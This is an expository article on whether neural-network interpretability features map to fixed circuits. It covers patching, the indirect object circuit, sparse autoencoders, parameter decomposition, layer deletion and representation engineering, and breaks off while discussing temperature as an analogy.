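# Can interpretability features be localised to fixed circuits in neural networks?

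## Features, circuits and what it would mean to locate one

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that explains the behaviour of neural networks by describing the computation inside them. Most of its explanations are in terms of features and circuits. A *feature* is an internal quantity that represents something, such as the fact that the input text is French. A *circuit* is a set of the network's parts, together with the connections between them, that carries out a particular computation, such as working out that the text is French. Locating a feature would mean identifying the parts that compute it. Whether this is possible is an open question, because a great many internal states can give a feature the same value, and the same parts may not produce all of them.

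### The parts of a transformer

Most of this research concerns transformers, the type of network behind ChatGPT, Claude and other large language models. A transformer splits its input text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers). Each vector then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer contains several attention heads and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) block, and each of these computes a new vector and adds it to the one passing through.

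An attention head moves information between tokens. For each token, the head computes weights over the tokens it can draw on, then adds information from them to the token's vector in proportion to those weights. This is how the vector for "it" can come to contain information about the noun that "it" refers to. An MLP block processes each token separately. It multiplies the token's vector by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each resulting number (the original transformer sets negative numbers to zero), and multiplies by a second matrix. The nonlinear function's outputs are the outputs of the block's neurons.

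The vector passing through is the *residual stream*. Heads and MLP blocks never overwrite it; they only add to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, use this fact to write the stream as a running total. After three layers it is

r₃ = r₀ + a₁ + m₁ + a₂ + m₂ + a₃ + m₃

where r₀ is the token's starting vector, a₁ is what the attention heads of layer 1 add, m₁ is what the MLP block of layer 1 adds, and so on. (The formula leaves out a rescaling step called layer normalisation.)

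The matrices stay fixed once training ends, but the *activations*, the numbers that the network's units take, change from one input to the next. The activations of a layer form a vector, and all the vectors that could occur there make up the layer's activation space. A layer with a thousand units has an activation space of a thousand dimensions.

### Many states, one value

Here, a feature is a function of the activations whose value researchers take to stand for a property of the input or a variable of the computation. This function can be *many-to-one*, meaning that different activations can give the same value. For example, if a layer has two neurons with activations h₁ and h₂, and the feature is their sum, then the states (3,1), (2,2) and (1,3) all give 4. Knowing that the feature equals 4 is therefore not enough to determine which of these states the network is in.

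Any weighted sum of a thousand activations likewise keeps the same value across a flat region of 999 dimensions. Using a single neuron as the feature has the same limitation, since h₁ = 3 is compatible with every value of h₂. Whether the differences that the feature discards matter depends on how later neurons use the activations. A later neuron that weights h₁ and h₂ equally receives the same input from all three states, while one that subtracts h₂ from h₁ receives 2, 0 and −2.

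The sum and the difference together determine the state, since h₁ is half of their total. *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), uses the same idea to define a feature. It passes a vector of activations through an invertible function and selects some of the resulting coordinates as the feature. Because an invertible function loses no information, all the coordinates together identify the state, but a selection of them normally does not. Features are useful because they leave out the rest of the state, since an indicator of French that changed with every other detail of the sentence would not indicate anything in particular.

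Matching each feature to a single neuron or attention head does not avoid the problem, because single neurons and single heads both respond to several kinds of seemingly unrelated input. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) reviews the evidence for this.

### Vehicle and content

Researchers also use the word "feature" both for things inside a network and for things in its input. The blog post *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* collects examples from two founding papers of the field. Olah and colleagues wrote in 2020 that early layers "contain features like edge or curve detectors", which places features inside the network, but they also treated features as things in the picture, such as a dog's head. Elhage and colleagues, in 2022, mostly used the word for things in the picture, such as a red colour or a dog's snout, and occasionally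 for directions in activation space.

Philosophers distinguish the *vehicle* of a representation, which is the internal state that carries it, from its *content*, which is what the state stands for. On a map, the lines are the vehicle and the coastline is the content. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) argues that what a network represents and which internal states it uses to represent it are separate research questions. A feature, in the sense of a function of the activations, is a vehicle, and its content is what it represents, for example that the text is French.

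Only the vehicle can have a location in the network, and one content may have several vehicles. A network could represent "this is French" with one direction in layer 5 and a different direction in layer 20. A researcher who found the first would have located a feature, but not everything in the network that represents French. Barez and colleagues give the same warning about refusal, where a language model declines a harmful request. Researchers have found a direction in the residual stream that can steer a model towards or away from refusing, but the model may also represent refusal in other ways that nobody has found.

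### Circuits and the experiments behind them

Mueller and colleagues define a circuit as a set of nodes and edges in the network's computation graph. The nodes are usually attention heads and MLP blocks, and the edges carry information from one node to another. In a much-studied example, a competent model completes the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". A circuit for this task is the set of heads and connections that produces "Mary" rather than "John".

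To find such collections, researchers set some activations by hand and watch the output. An *ablation* removes a component's contribution by replacing it with zero, with its average over many inputs, or with its value on some other input. Conmy and colleagues compare these choices in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) and report the objection that zeros and averages push the network into states it would rarely reach on its own. An ablation can show that a behaviour depends on a component's contribution for the inputs tested.

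*Patching* copies activations from a run on one chosen input into a run on another. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates it with the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The experimenter saves the output of one MLP block from a run on the Louvre prompt, substitutes it for that block's output in a run on the Colosseum prompt, and checks whether "Paris" has become more likely relative to "Rome". If so, the block carries information about the landmark. The same procedure can find where the model stores the language of the text if the source is an Italian version of the Colosseum prompt. Patching can show that an activation carries a difference between two inputs and that this difference affects the output, but it cannot detect information that the inputs share.

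The direction of the copy also matters. Copying activations from a run that goes right into one that goes wrong tests whether they suffice to restore the behaviour, while copying the other way tests whether the behaviour needs them. Suppose component C fires if either A or B does. Spoiling A alone changes nothing, because B still activates C, so an experimenter who spoils one component at a time will wrongly rule out both. If C needs both A and B, restoring only one has no effect, so restoring one component at a time misses them. Heimersheim and Nanda add that researchers typically don't claim to have found the smallest circuit, and test only whether the components they have are enough.

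### Three questions inside "localised"

A claim that some feature "is localised" may answer any of these questions:

1. **Reading.** Can one read the feature's value at a single place in activation space, such as a fixed direction in one layer?
2. **Computing.** Does one set of components compute that value?
3. **Stability.** Is it the same set for different inputs, and in different training runs of the same kind of network?

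The two-neuron layer shows how different components can produce a feature that is read out in the same way. Suppose component A adds 4 to h₁ whenever the sentence contains a common French word such as "le", component B adds 4 to h₂ whenever it contains an accented letter, and a sum of 4 or more counts as French. A sentence with "le" and no accents gives the state (4,0), while a sentence with accents and no such word gives (0,4). The sum is 4 both times, so the same readout detects French in both sentences. Yet ablating A stops the detection of French in the first sentence and makes no difference to the second. One could define the circuit as A and B together, which gives a single set of components for both sentences, but one of the two contributes nothing in each case. Whether the circuit is stable therefore depends on whether it includes the components that could contribute or only those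 that did.

In a real transformer, a feature can have a single clean direction in the residual stream while dozens of components each contribute a little of its value, in proportions that vary with the input. The stream is the sum of the starting vector and the outputs of every attention head and MLP block so far. Reading a direction means taking a weighted sum of the stream's coordinates, so the result also has one term for the starting vector and one for each head and block. The size of each term can't be recovered from the total alone.

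A probe (a small classifier that predicts a property from a network's activations) can also read a value that the rest of the network ignores. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, cite experiments in which language models encoded linguistic properties that their training task did not require, and others in which a probe's accuracy was a poor guide to how much the property mattered for behaviour. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, explain that if a probe predicts refusal from a layer's activations, this shows that refusal is readable there but not that the layer computes it, because an earlier layer might encode something else that affects both those activations and the refusal.

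Interventions address the question about computing more directly, but they do not immediately settle it. Joshi and colleagues argue that an ablation which suppresses a behaviour shows an effect on the prompts tested, but does not yet identify a unique location. Hu and colleagues give an example from neuroscience that shows why. Silencing a certain brain region in a zebra finch immediately disrupts its song, but the bird recovers after permanent damage to the same region. The sudden silencing had upset circuits downstream, so the disruption did not prove that the silenced region produces the song.

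The benchmark of Mueller and colleagues puts the questions about reading and computing in separate tracks, one for finding a circuit and one for finding a variable. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports on a competition with the same division. Success in one track doesn't guarantee success in the other. For arithmetic in the model Llama-3.1 8B, the best methods found circuits whose distance from the full model's behaviour was 0.00, on a measure that combines circuits of many sizes, compared with 0.75 for random circuits. In the other track, researchers looked for a variable representing the carried 1 in two-digit addition. They tested each candidate feature by patching. For example, they copied its value from "30+47=", where nothing carries, into "17+25=" and checked whether the model then answered 32 instead of 42. At the best layer, the best method produced the predicted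 answer 65% of the time. The comparison is loose because the circuit score also covers subtraction. Still, it seems possible to find the parts of the model that do the arithmetic without finding a carried 1 among the quantities they pass along, and Llama may add in a way that doesn't involve one.

Even in the easiest cases, a feature's location is not completely stable. In a multiple-choice question, the token that holds the correct answer comes later when the question is longer, so Mueller and colleagues let the location of a variable depend on the input. This movement is harmless as long as a rule determines the location from the input. It would be more serious if the feature depended on different attention heads for different inputs, or on different parts of the network after a second training run.

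Researchers lean towards one of three views of what features are. The first is that features are directions in activation space, connected by fixed circuits. This view owes much to an analogy in Olah's *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (2022), which compared a network's parameters to a compiled program, its activations to the program's memory and its features to the variables. The second is that features are macroscopic quantities like temperature, which is determined by the detailed state of a system but is the same across enormously many such states and can't be attributed to particular molecules. The third is that features depend on how one describes the network. Williams and colleagues come close to this view when they deny that a network has one true decomposition into parts. The three views differ on which functions of the activations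 may count as features, whether a behaviour has one circuit or several, whether a circuit stays the same across inputs and training runs, and whether trained networks meet the conditions that make temperature a usable quantity in a gas.

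## The view that features are directions joined by fixed circuits

Someone who reverse engineers a compiled program has the machine code but no variable names. They may find an instruction that adds 5 to the value in one memory location and stores the result in another, but they learn little from it until they know what the two locations hold. Olah thinks interpretability researchers are in almost the same position. A parameter determines how one activation affects a later one, so researchers can't understand the parameter until they know what both activations represent.

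The comparison also suggests a way to understand a network without checking what it does on every possible input, which is infeasible because the number of inputs grows exponentially with their dimension. Programmers avoid the same problem by reading the code, which is a finite description covering every input. A network's parameters are also a finite description, but people can read them only if the activations divide into variables that can be understood separately. Olah therefore wants features to be independent units. He is dissatisfied with definitions that count any function of the input as a feature, because they treat a detector for "car or cat" the same as a detector for "car". If features are independent units, each parameter connects two of them, and a circuit is a section of the program that is fixed by training and stays the same for every input.

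### Directions and superposition

The *linear representation hypothesis* is a claim about what these variables look like. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, call a representation linear if its features correspond to directions in activation space. If the features have values x₁, x₂ and so on, and their directions are W₁, W₂ and so on, the activation vector is

x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + …

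The values are almost certainly nonlinear functions of the input, since no weighted sum of pixels will detect a dog. Only the step from the values to the activations is linear. In the best-known example, subtracting the word vector for "man" from the one for "king" and adding the one for "woman" gives roughly the vector for "queen". Elhage and colleagues expect that networks will tend to use this format because most of their computation is linear. A neuron first takes a weighted sum of its inputs, so it can read a direction in one step, while a more complicated code might take extra layers to decode.

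The hypothesis doesn't specify which directions correspond to features. There is no reason to expect individual coordinates of the residual stream to be meaningful, because rotating the whole space and adjusting the matrices that read from it and write to it would leave the network's behaviour unchanged. In an MLP layer, however, the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, which distinguishes the neuron directions from others and may encourage features to align with them. Elhage and colleagues call the neuron directions a *privileged basis*.

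A layer with a thousand units can have only a thousand mutually perpendicular directions, and a language model presumably needs more features than that. *Superposition* is the hypothesis that the network fits in more features by giving them directions that are only nearly perpendicular, which causes some interference between them. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated this in small networks trained to compress a list of feature values into fewer dimensions and then reconstruct it. With five features and two dimensions, a network trained on features that were usually present kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When the features were usually absent, it stored more than two.

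A geometric example shows why it matters that features are rarely active. Five directions spread evenly around a plane are 72 degrees apart. If one feature has the value 1 and the others are absent, a reading along either neighbouring direction gives 0.31. Subtracting 0.31 from every reading and setting negative results to zero removes these false signals and leaves 0.69 for the true one. But if two features that are not neighbours both have the value 1, the same procedure gives zero for both and 0.31 for the absent feature between them. A network can tolerate such mistakes if they are rare, which they are when few features are active at a time. Elhage and colleagues showed that superposition happens in toy networks, but said it was very unclear what carries over to real ones.

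### How a sparse autoencoder recovers directions

In a layer with superposition, single neurons respond to mixtures. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, describe a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that tries to separate such mixtures. In the version of Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, it takes an activation vector x and computes

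c = ReLU(Mx + b)

x̂ = c₁f₁ + c₂f₂ + …

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. The vectors f₁, f₂ and so on are the rows of the matrix M and form the SAE's dictionary of directions. The coefficients c give the amount of each direction in x, and x̂ is the attempted reconstruction. Training adjusts M and b to minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + α‖c‖₁

The reconstruction term, ‖x − x̂‖², is the squared distance between the original and the copy. The sparsity term, α‖c‖₁, is the sum of the coefficients multiplied by a constant α, and it pushes the SAE to use few directions at a time. A larger α gives fewer active directions and a worse copy. Cunningham and colleagues fixed the length of every dictionary vector. Otherwise, the SAE could have lowered the sparsity term by shrinking the coefficients and lengthening the vectors to compensate.

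Bricken and colleagues applied the method to a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons, using dictionaries of up to 131,072 directions. Recovering 131,072 unknown numbers from 512 known ones is possible only if nearly all the unknowns are zero, because otherwise many different sets of values would fit. Bricken and colleagues chose a simple autoencoder over more powerful algorithms because those might have found features that the model itself can't extract. An SAE resembles the model's own MLP blocks, so the model can plausibly extract whatever the SAE can.

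The loss doesn't include the language model's output, so researchers can use the output as a separate check. Cunningham and colleagues found a direction that was active on apostrophes, and removing it mainly made the model less likely to predict "s" as the next token. They also patched activations direction by direction in "Mary and John" sentences, and needed fewer SAE directions than principal components (the directions along which activations vary most) to bring the output equally close to its target. This is evidence that the model uses at least some of the directions, but not that the dictionary is the model's own list of variables, since the directions found depend partly on the dictionary's size and random starting point. Bricken and colleagues declined to say whether models are really composed of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact.

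Olah later separated linearity from one-dimensionality, which the original statement of the hypothesis had treated as one idea. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), he argued that linearity means the network represents two features together by adding their vectors, and a more intense feature by a longer vector. Neither condition requires a feature to be one-dimensional. The days of the week, for example, could lie on a circle. If the vector for midnight on Tuesday fell between those for Tuesday and Wednesday, it would be more natural to treat the circle as one two-dimensional feature than as seven separate ones. Such a feature would still have a location, but it would be a plane in which no single direction is special.

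### The indirect object circuit

The best-known attempt to follow variables through a whole computation dates from 2022. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads. The task was the one from the earlier example: after "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", the next word should be the indirect object, "Mary". The model preferred the right name to the wrong one 99.3% of the time. One can solve the task by listing the names, discarding any that occur twice and giving the one that remains. Wang and colleagues claimed that 26 heads do roughly this. In the example, the main groups work as follows:

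| Heads | Attend from | Attend to | Pass on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous token heads | the word after the first "John" | the first "John" | that the preceding word was "John" |
| Duplicate token heads | the second "John" | the first "John" | that the name is a repeat, and where it first came |
| Induction heads | the second "John" | the word after the first "John" | the same, worked out with the help of the previous token heads |
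| S-inhibition heads | the final "to" | the second "John" | which name and which position to avoid |
| Name mover heads | the final "to" | "Mary" | the name "Mary", as the answer |
| Negative name mover heads | the final "to" | "Mary" | a smaller push against "Mary" |

(The S stands for the subject of the sentence, John. The remaining group consists of backup heads, which take over if an experimenter disables the name movers.)

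The researchers found these groups by working backwards from the output with *path patching*. They ran the model on the original sentence but replaced one head's contribution with its contribution on a version with three unrelated names. They changed only the direct route from that head to a chosen target, to exclude effects passing through other heads. When the target was the output, three heads, the name movers, stood out as helping the right answer. The researchers next targeted the name movers' queries, the vectors that determine which tokens a head attends to. Four heads, the S-inhibition heads, strongly affected these queries. Without their signal, the name movers attended more to the first "John".

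Wang and colleagues also tested what information the heads pass on, which can't be inferred from a head's importance alone. They confirmed that name movers copy names. In over 95% of cases, the name that a name mover read was among the five tokens it promoted most, against under 20% for an average head. They then built sentences that let them vary the repeated name and its position separately. Changing the position signal from the duplicate token and induction heads did at least 88% as much damage as patching the S-inhibition heads, while changing the name but keeping the positions did less than 8% as much. These heads were therefore passing on a pointer to the first "John", much like a variable in a program, rather than the name itself.

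The explanation also made a successful prediction. If the model works by detecting the repeated name, it should make more mistakes when both names are repeated. When Wang and colleagues added a sentence about Mary in the middle of the passage, the model preferred "John" 23% of the time, up from under 1%. An extra sentence about John had no such effect.

When Wang and colleagues replaced the attention heads outside the circuit with averages, the model kept 87% of its preference for "Mary", measured as the difference between its scores for the two names. In a harder test, they checked whether the circuit was complete. If it is, removing some of its heads should have the same effect whether or not the rest of the model is present. That held for random selections of heads and for whole groups, but a targeted search found selections for which the two results differed by as much as 87% of the original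 preference, so something outside the circuit could do part of its work. These tests left the MLP blocks in place. Removing all the MLP blocks after the first layer destroyed the model's ability to do the task, so the 26 heads carry out the part of the algorithm that moves information around, with the help of blocks whose role nobody had explained. The results come from sentences built from 15 templates, and the set of heads may differ for other prompts.

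### Finer parts than heads

Attention heads are large units, and circuits built only from them leave out the MLP blocks. In 2025 Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic introduced a method that covers these blocks with *transcoders*. A transcoder resembles an SAE, but it predicts an MLP block's output from the block's input instead of reconstructing a single vector. In the cross-layer version, each feature reads from one layer and can write to that layer and all later ones. Researchers substitute the transcoder for the MLP blocks to get a replacement model, then draw an *attribution graph* for a single prompt. The graph's nodes are the active features, and its edges show how much each feature contributes to later features and to the output. Error nodes represent what the transcoder failed to reproduce.

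*Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, tests the method on a task that others had already partly explained. GPT-2 small completes "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", where the answer should be a number above 11. Earlier work had found MLP neurons that promote years later than the starting year and suppress earlier ones. Goodfire's graph did contain features for larger numbers, but they behaved differently from the neurons. One of the most influential promoted large numbers whatever the starting year, so it could favour 62 even when the starting year was 90. Another contributed only when the starting year was between 6 and 14. The transcoder seems to have split a computation that the neurons perform for many starting years into pieces fitted to the prompt under study. The graph would therefore give a researcher the right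 general idea of the task but a doubtful account of how the model does it.

This is a reason to work with the network's own parts. Most researchers had given up on neurons because so many respond to unrelated things, but Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that they gave up too early. Their main test used Llama 3.1 8B and subject–verb agreement, such as choosing "are" rather than "is" after "The parents". For each of four sentence patterns, they scored every neuron or SAE feature on 300 pairs of sentences, kept the highest-scoring ones as the circuit, and tested it on 40 new pairs. They replaced every activation outside the circuit with its average to see whether the behaviour survived, then did the same inside the circuit to see whether the behaviour vanished.

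Earlier comparisons used the coordinates of the MLP block's output, where the block's second matrix has already mixed the neurons together. Arora and colleagues instead used the neurons' own activations, which form a privileged basis, and the circuits became about 100 times smaller. They also replaced the usual scoring method with RelP, which estimates each neuron's effect by treating the nonlinear steps as linear for the input in question. With both changes, about 200 neurons reproduced the behaviour almost perfectly, and neuron circuits did as well as SAE feature circuits of the same size.

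The same researchers then asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, which requires getting from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin. They found 257 neurons with high scores and picked out 23 whose descriptions made sense, in six groups such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states. For most of a set of 50 similar questions, turning a single "say a capital" neuron up or down could switch the model's top answer from the capital to the state.

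This is better evidence that circuits are made of fixed parts than a graph of transcoder features is, because the neurons are in the network whether or not anyone trains a dictionary. But a small circuit for one task doesn't show that each of its neurons has only one meaning. One of the 200 neurons that matter for "The parents are" can also respond to something unrelated in a recipe. Arora and colleagues also allow a circuit's neurons and connections to differ between inputs, which is a weaker claim than saying that one fixed circuit handles every input.

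### Splitting the weights

*Parameter decomposition* takes the comparison with a compiled program more literally and looks for the parts of a circuit in the weights (the code) instead of the activations (the memory). *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) argues that if training writes mechanisms into the weights, the weights are a natural place to look for them. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) splits each weight matrix into a sum of simple matrices called subcomponents, each of which reads from one direction and writes to one direction. A matrix can have more subcomponents than it has rows or columns, which allows for superposition.

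Many sums would give the same matrix, so the method needs a rule for choosing one. It looks for subcomponents such that the network needs as few as possible on any given input. To test which are needed, it trains a small network to predict how important each subcomponent is for that input, scales down the unimportant ones by random amounts and checks that the output stays the same. The amounts are random because two subcomponents might cancel each other out. Removing both would then leave the output unchanged even though removing either one alone would change it, so a method that only removed them together would wrongly classify both as unimportant. In 2025 this worked on toy networks whose mechanisms the researchers already knew.

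A year later, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, decomposed a small language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. As well as removing subcomponents at random, they searched for the most damaging removals. The decomposition used about 10,000 subcomponents, of which the model needed an average of 205 for each token. The number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 (on a slightly different count) as the number available varied over an eightfold range, whereas the number of transcoder features grew roughly in line with the size of the dictionary. This is some of the best evidence that a network has a definite set of parts, and that the number found isn't just a product of the method's settings.

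The parts don't line up with attention heads, though. The model had a head that mostly attended to the previous token, like those in the indirect object circuit. Bushnaq and colleagues traced this behaviour to a pair of subcomponents with weights in several heads of that layer. Removing the interaction between the two destroyed attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended to them strongly. Attributing the behaviour to the one head would have identified where it was strongest but missed the other heads involved.

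The subcomponents also reproduce the model imperfectly. With only the supposedly necessary ones switched on, the model predicted text about as well as the original had after 8 to 12% of its training. When the researchers searched for damaging removals with 160 optimisation steps instead of 20, the output drifted about thirty times further from the original. They argue that complete resistance to such searches would not necessarily be desirable, but some of the parts labelled unnecessary clearly affect the output. Even a perfect decomposition would give a fixed set of parts, with different inputs using different selections of them, just as each run of an ordinary program executes only some of its lines.

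### Why training might favour a shared feature

Besides the empirical evidence, there is an argument that training should produce localised features. Suppose a model has to detect whether a text is French in order to choose the next word, make adjectives agree and pick the right quotation marks. Each of these computations could detect the language separately, but each copy of the detector would take up capacity, and training would improve it only through mistakes in its own task. The copy used for quotation marks might learn to recognise accents but never learn that "le" is French. If all three computations read one upstream feature, training on mistakes in any of them improves it for all three. Training should therefore tend towards a single shared feature at a definite place in activation space. The residual stream makes this easy, because whatever one layer adds to it stays available to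 later layers.

The argument assumes that the later computations need the same fact. They might need similar but different ones, such as the language of the text so far and the language of the next word, which differ just before an English quotation in a French text. The argument also assumes that the fact is ready in time. A computation in layer 3 can't use a feature that the model only finishes in layer 10, so it may need a rough version of its own. Finally, the argument assumes that duplicates are wasteful enough for training to remove them, which isn't always true. Wang and colleagues suspect that GPT-2 small has backup heads because its training switched off parts of the network at random, which made spares useful.

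If the argument is right, changing a feature at its shared location should affect everything that depends on it. The experiments above mostly test one use of a feature at a time. Suppressing the "Texas" neurons changed which capital the model gave, but if they encode a shared feature for Texas, suppressing them should also change the model's answers about the state's governor and neighbours.

Even if every assumption holds, the argument is about where later computations read a feature and gives little information about which components compute it. In the indirect object circuit, the S-inhibition heads read the position of the first "John" from one place in the residual stream, but both duplicate token heads and induction heads write it there, using different methods. Similarly, in the two-neuron layer's French detector, two components add to one total. Later computations would read only the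 total, so training would not favour merging the two components unless the network needed the capacity for something else.

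## The view that features are macroscopic quantities, like temperature

On the second view, features of a neural network are quantities like temperature, and each summarises so many small contributions that researchers shouldn't expect to find a few parts responsible for it. Someone who wants to know whether a bath is too hot needs its temperature, not the velocity of every molecule. Similarly, if later computations in the network depend only on a total, it may not matter which components contributed to it.

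Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott make the general case in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), an essay in the online magazine AI Frontiers. They argue that large AI models are complex systems, with a huge number of parts joined by many weak, nonlinear connections. Scientists usually study such systems through their higher-level properties. Meteorologists don't trace every molecule in the atmosphere, and few psychologists explain behaviour by adding up the contributions of single neurons. They conclude that interpretability researchers should likewise begin with patterns of activity across many neurons.

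Hendrycks and Hiscott also doubt that a mechanistic explanation of a whole model could be both accurate and short enough to understand. The weights of an advanced model take up terabytes, while an explanation a person can keep in mind is perhaps a paragraph long. If a paragraph could fully describe what the weights do, the model would be needlessly large. A short explanation must therefore omit things, and they expect these to include the unusual cases, which often matter most for safety. One of their examples is a 2023 study of Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters. After months of work, the researchers found a group of components that seemed to be involved in one task, but these did worse when the task's format changed slightly.

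The objection about length applies to macroscopic explanations too, since a single number for how honest a model is being leaves out far more than a circuit does. Temperature also leaves out almost everything about a gas, but the missing details make no difference to most of what people want to predict. The argument therefore depends on the further premise that networks have quantities for which the missing details matter just as little.

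In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) answers the argument from complexity by saying that neural networks are closed, deterministic systems that people designed and built, so they should be easier to understand than organisms, which biologists haven't given up trying to understand. Researchers can indeed record every activation and rerun the model with one of them changed, which meteorologists can't do with molecules. But a complete record doesn't mean that the best explanation is a detailed one. A physicist who simulates a gas can inspect every molecule, and would still use the temperature to predict the pressure.

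### Removing whole layers

Hendrycks and Hiscott see strong support for their approach in the fact that models often behave much as before when researchers remove entire layers. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Engineering*, had already cited such results as incompatible with a purely circuit-based account of how networks work. The original experiments used image networks with residual streams, and *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports repeating them with transformers. Only the first layer was crucial. Deleting any other single layer barely increased perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text.

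The residual stream helps explain why a model can keep working after a layer is deleted. The stream is a running total, so deleting layer 2 removes that layer's addition but keeps layer 1's. Later layers still add to it, although their additions change somewhat because their input is different. The model can keep working if each layer only slightly improves an estimate already in the stream. A feature's value would then build up over many layers, and no single layer would be essential, just as no single molecule is essential to the temperature of a gas.

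How much deleting a layer matters depends on the layer and on the test. *No Free Swap* (2026) reports that GPT-2 Medium, which has 24 layers, kept 96.6% of its accuracy on six benchmarks without a middle layer that a swapping test had marked as redundant, but only 62.5% without the first layer. In *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers* (2024), models still answered benchmark questions well after losing many layers, but their predictions of the next token in ordinary text got worse in proportion to the number removed. The deleted layers had evidently been doing something that the benchmark questions didn't test.

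The layers also differ from one another in a way that molecules of the same gas don't. Two helium atoms can trade velocities without changing the temperature. But *Transformer Layers as Painters* (2024) replaced a run of middle layers with copies of the middlemost one, and performance quickly fell to the level of guessing. This did more harm than any other rearrangement the paper tested.

The deletions also don't rule out circuits. If each circuit uses parts of only a few layers, deleting one layer could ruin a handful of abilities and hardly change an average over thousands of questions. Other parts of the model may also take over from the deleted ones, as the backup heads in GPT-2 small do. The deletions are better evidence against the stricter view that every layer needs the exact output of the one before it, as the steps of a compiled program often do.

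### Finding and using a pattern without a circuit

Zou and colleagues took their approach from a debate in neuroscience over whether cognition results from connections between individual neurons, which they call the Sherringtonian view, or from patterns of activity across whole populations, the Hopfieldian view. They proposed *representation engineering* as the counterpart of the Hopfieldian view for neural networks. *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025), a survey, describes its two steps as reading, in which researchers find a pattern associated with a concept, and control, in which they change that pattern to influence the model.

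To find a pattern for honesty, for example, the experimenter runs the model twice on the same text, once with an instruction to be honest and once with an instruction to be dishonest. Subtracting one activation vector from the other removes most of what the two runs have in common and leaves what the instruction changed. The experimenter collects many such differences and computes their first principal component, the direction along which they vary most. It is necessary to reverse the sign of every other difference first. The method subtracts the average of the data before it looks for variation, so it would otherwise discard the very change that all the pairs share. The resulting direction v is the *reading vector*. For a new activation vector R, the reading is

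R · v = R₁v₁ + R₂v₂ + …

Zou and colleagues found that between 5 and 128 examples were usually enough.

The simplest form of control adds v to the activations or subtracts it. Another form removes the pattern altogether:

R′ = R − ((R · v) / ‖v‖²) v

In the layer with two neurons, if v = (1,1), the reading is the sum h₁ + h₂. The formula turns (3,1), (2,2) and (1,3) into (1,−1), (0,0) and (−1,1). The sum becomes zero in all three cases, and the difference h₁ − h₂ doesn't change. The experimenter can do this without knowing which components produced the activations or which will read them.

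Zou and colleagues tested a reading vector for truthfulness on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The largest Llama 2 chat model got 29.9% right when scored by the answer it gave the highest probability. Choosing answers by the reading instead raised accuracy to between 65.9% and 69.8%, depending on the examples used to find the vector. Asking the model in words how truthful each answer was gave 59.2%, so some of the gain came from posing the question differently. The remaining gain suggests that the activations contain information about truth that the model's answers don't reflect. Zou and colleagues also concluded that the models have a consistent concept of truth, since vectors found from three different sets of examples worked about equally well. This is weaker evidence, because vectors pointing in different directions can have similar accuracy.

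Like a probe, a reading vector shows only a correlation, so Zou and colleagues also ran experiments in which they manipulated the model's representations. Making a model more honest in this way raised its TruthfulQA accuracy by 18.1 percentage points. Hendrycks and Hiscott list later uses of representation engineering by their group, including making models unlearn dangerous knowledge, making them more robust to adversarial attacks and editing their values.

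Steering can be less reliable than its average effect suggests. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) reviews experiments in which adding a vector had the intended effect on average but had no effect, or the opposite effect, on some inputs. Some behaviours didn't respond to steering at all. These results show how reliably the pattern affects behaviour, but they don't show how the model produced the pattern. A reading vector is also the same kind of mathematical object as a direction in an SAE's dictionary. Representation engineering is therefore compatible with circuits, although it doesn't require them.

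### Two definitions of temperature

Hendrycks and Hiscott write about the weather and don't mention temperature. The comparison with temperature appears in a thesis on causal variables by Chalupka (2017), in *Automated Macro-scale Causal Hypothesis Formation Based on Micro-scale Observation*. Among Chalupka's examples of macroscopic variables are the temperature of a gas, the climate pattern El Niño and the presence of a face in a picture. All are many-to-one functions of a detailed state, whether of particles, of the Pacific Ocean or of pixels. (The setting called "temperature" in language models, which controls how randomly they choose the next token, is a different thing.)

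Physicists define temperature in two ways. The kinetic definition, for a gas of single atoms such as helium, is

(3/2)kT = mean of ½mv²

where T is the temperature, m is the mass of an atom, v is its speed and k is Boltzmann's constant, about 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. Speeds are relative to the gas as a whole, so a bottle of helium doesn't become hotter by travelling on a train. At 300 kelvin, roughly room temperature, the mean energy is about 6.2 × 10⁻²¹ joules, and a helium atom with that energy moves at about 1,370 metres per second.

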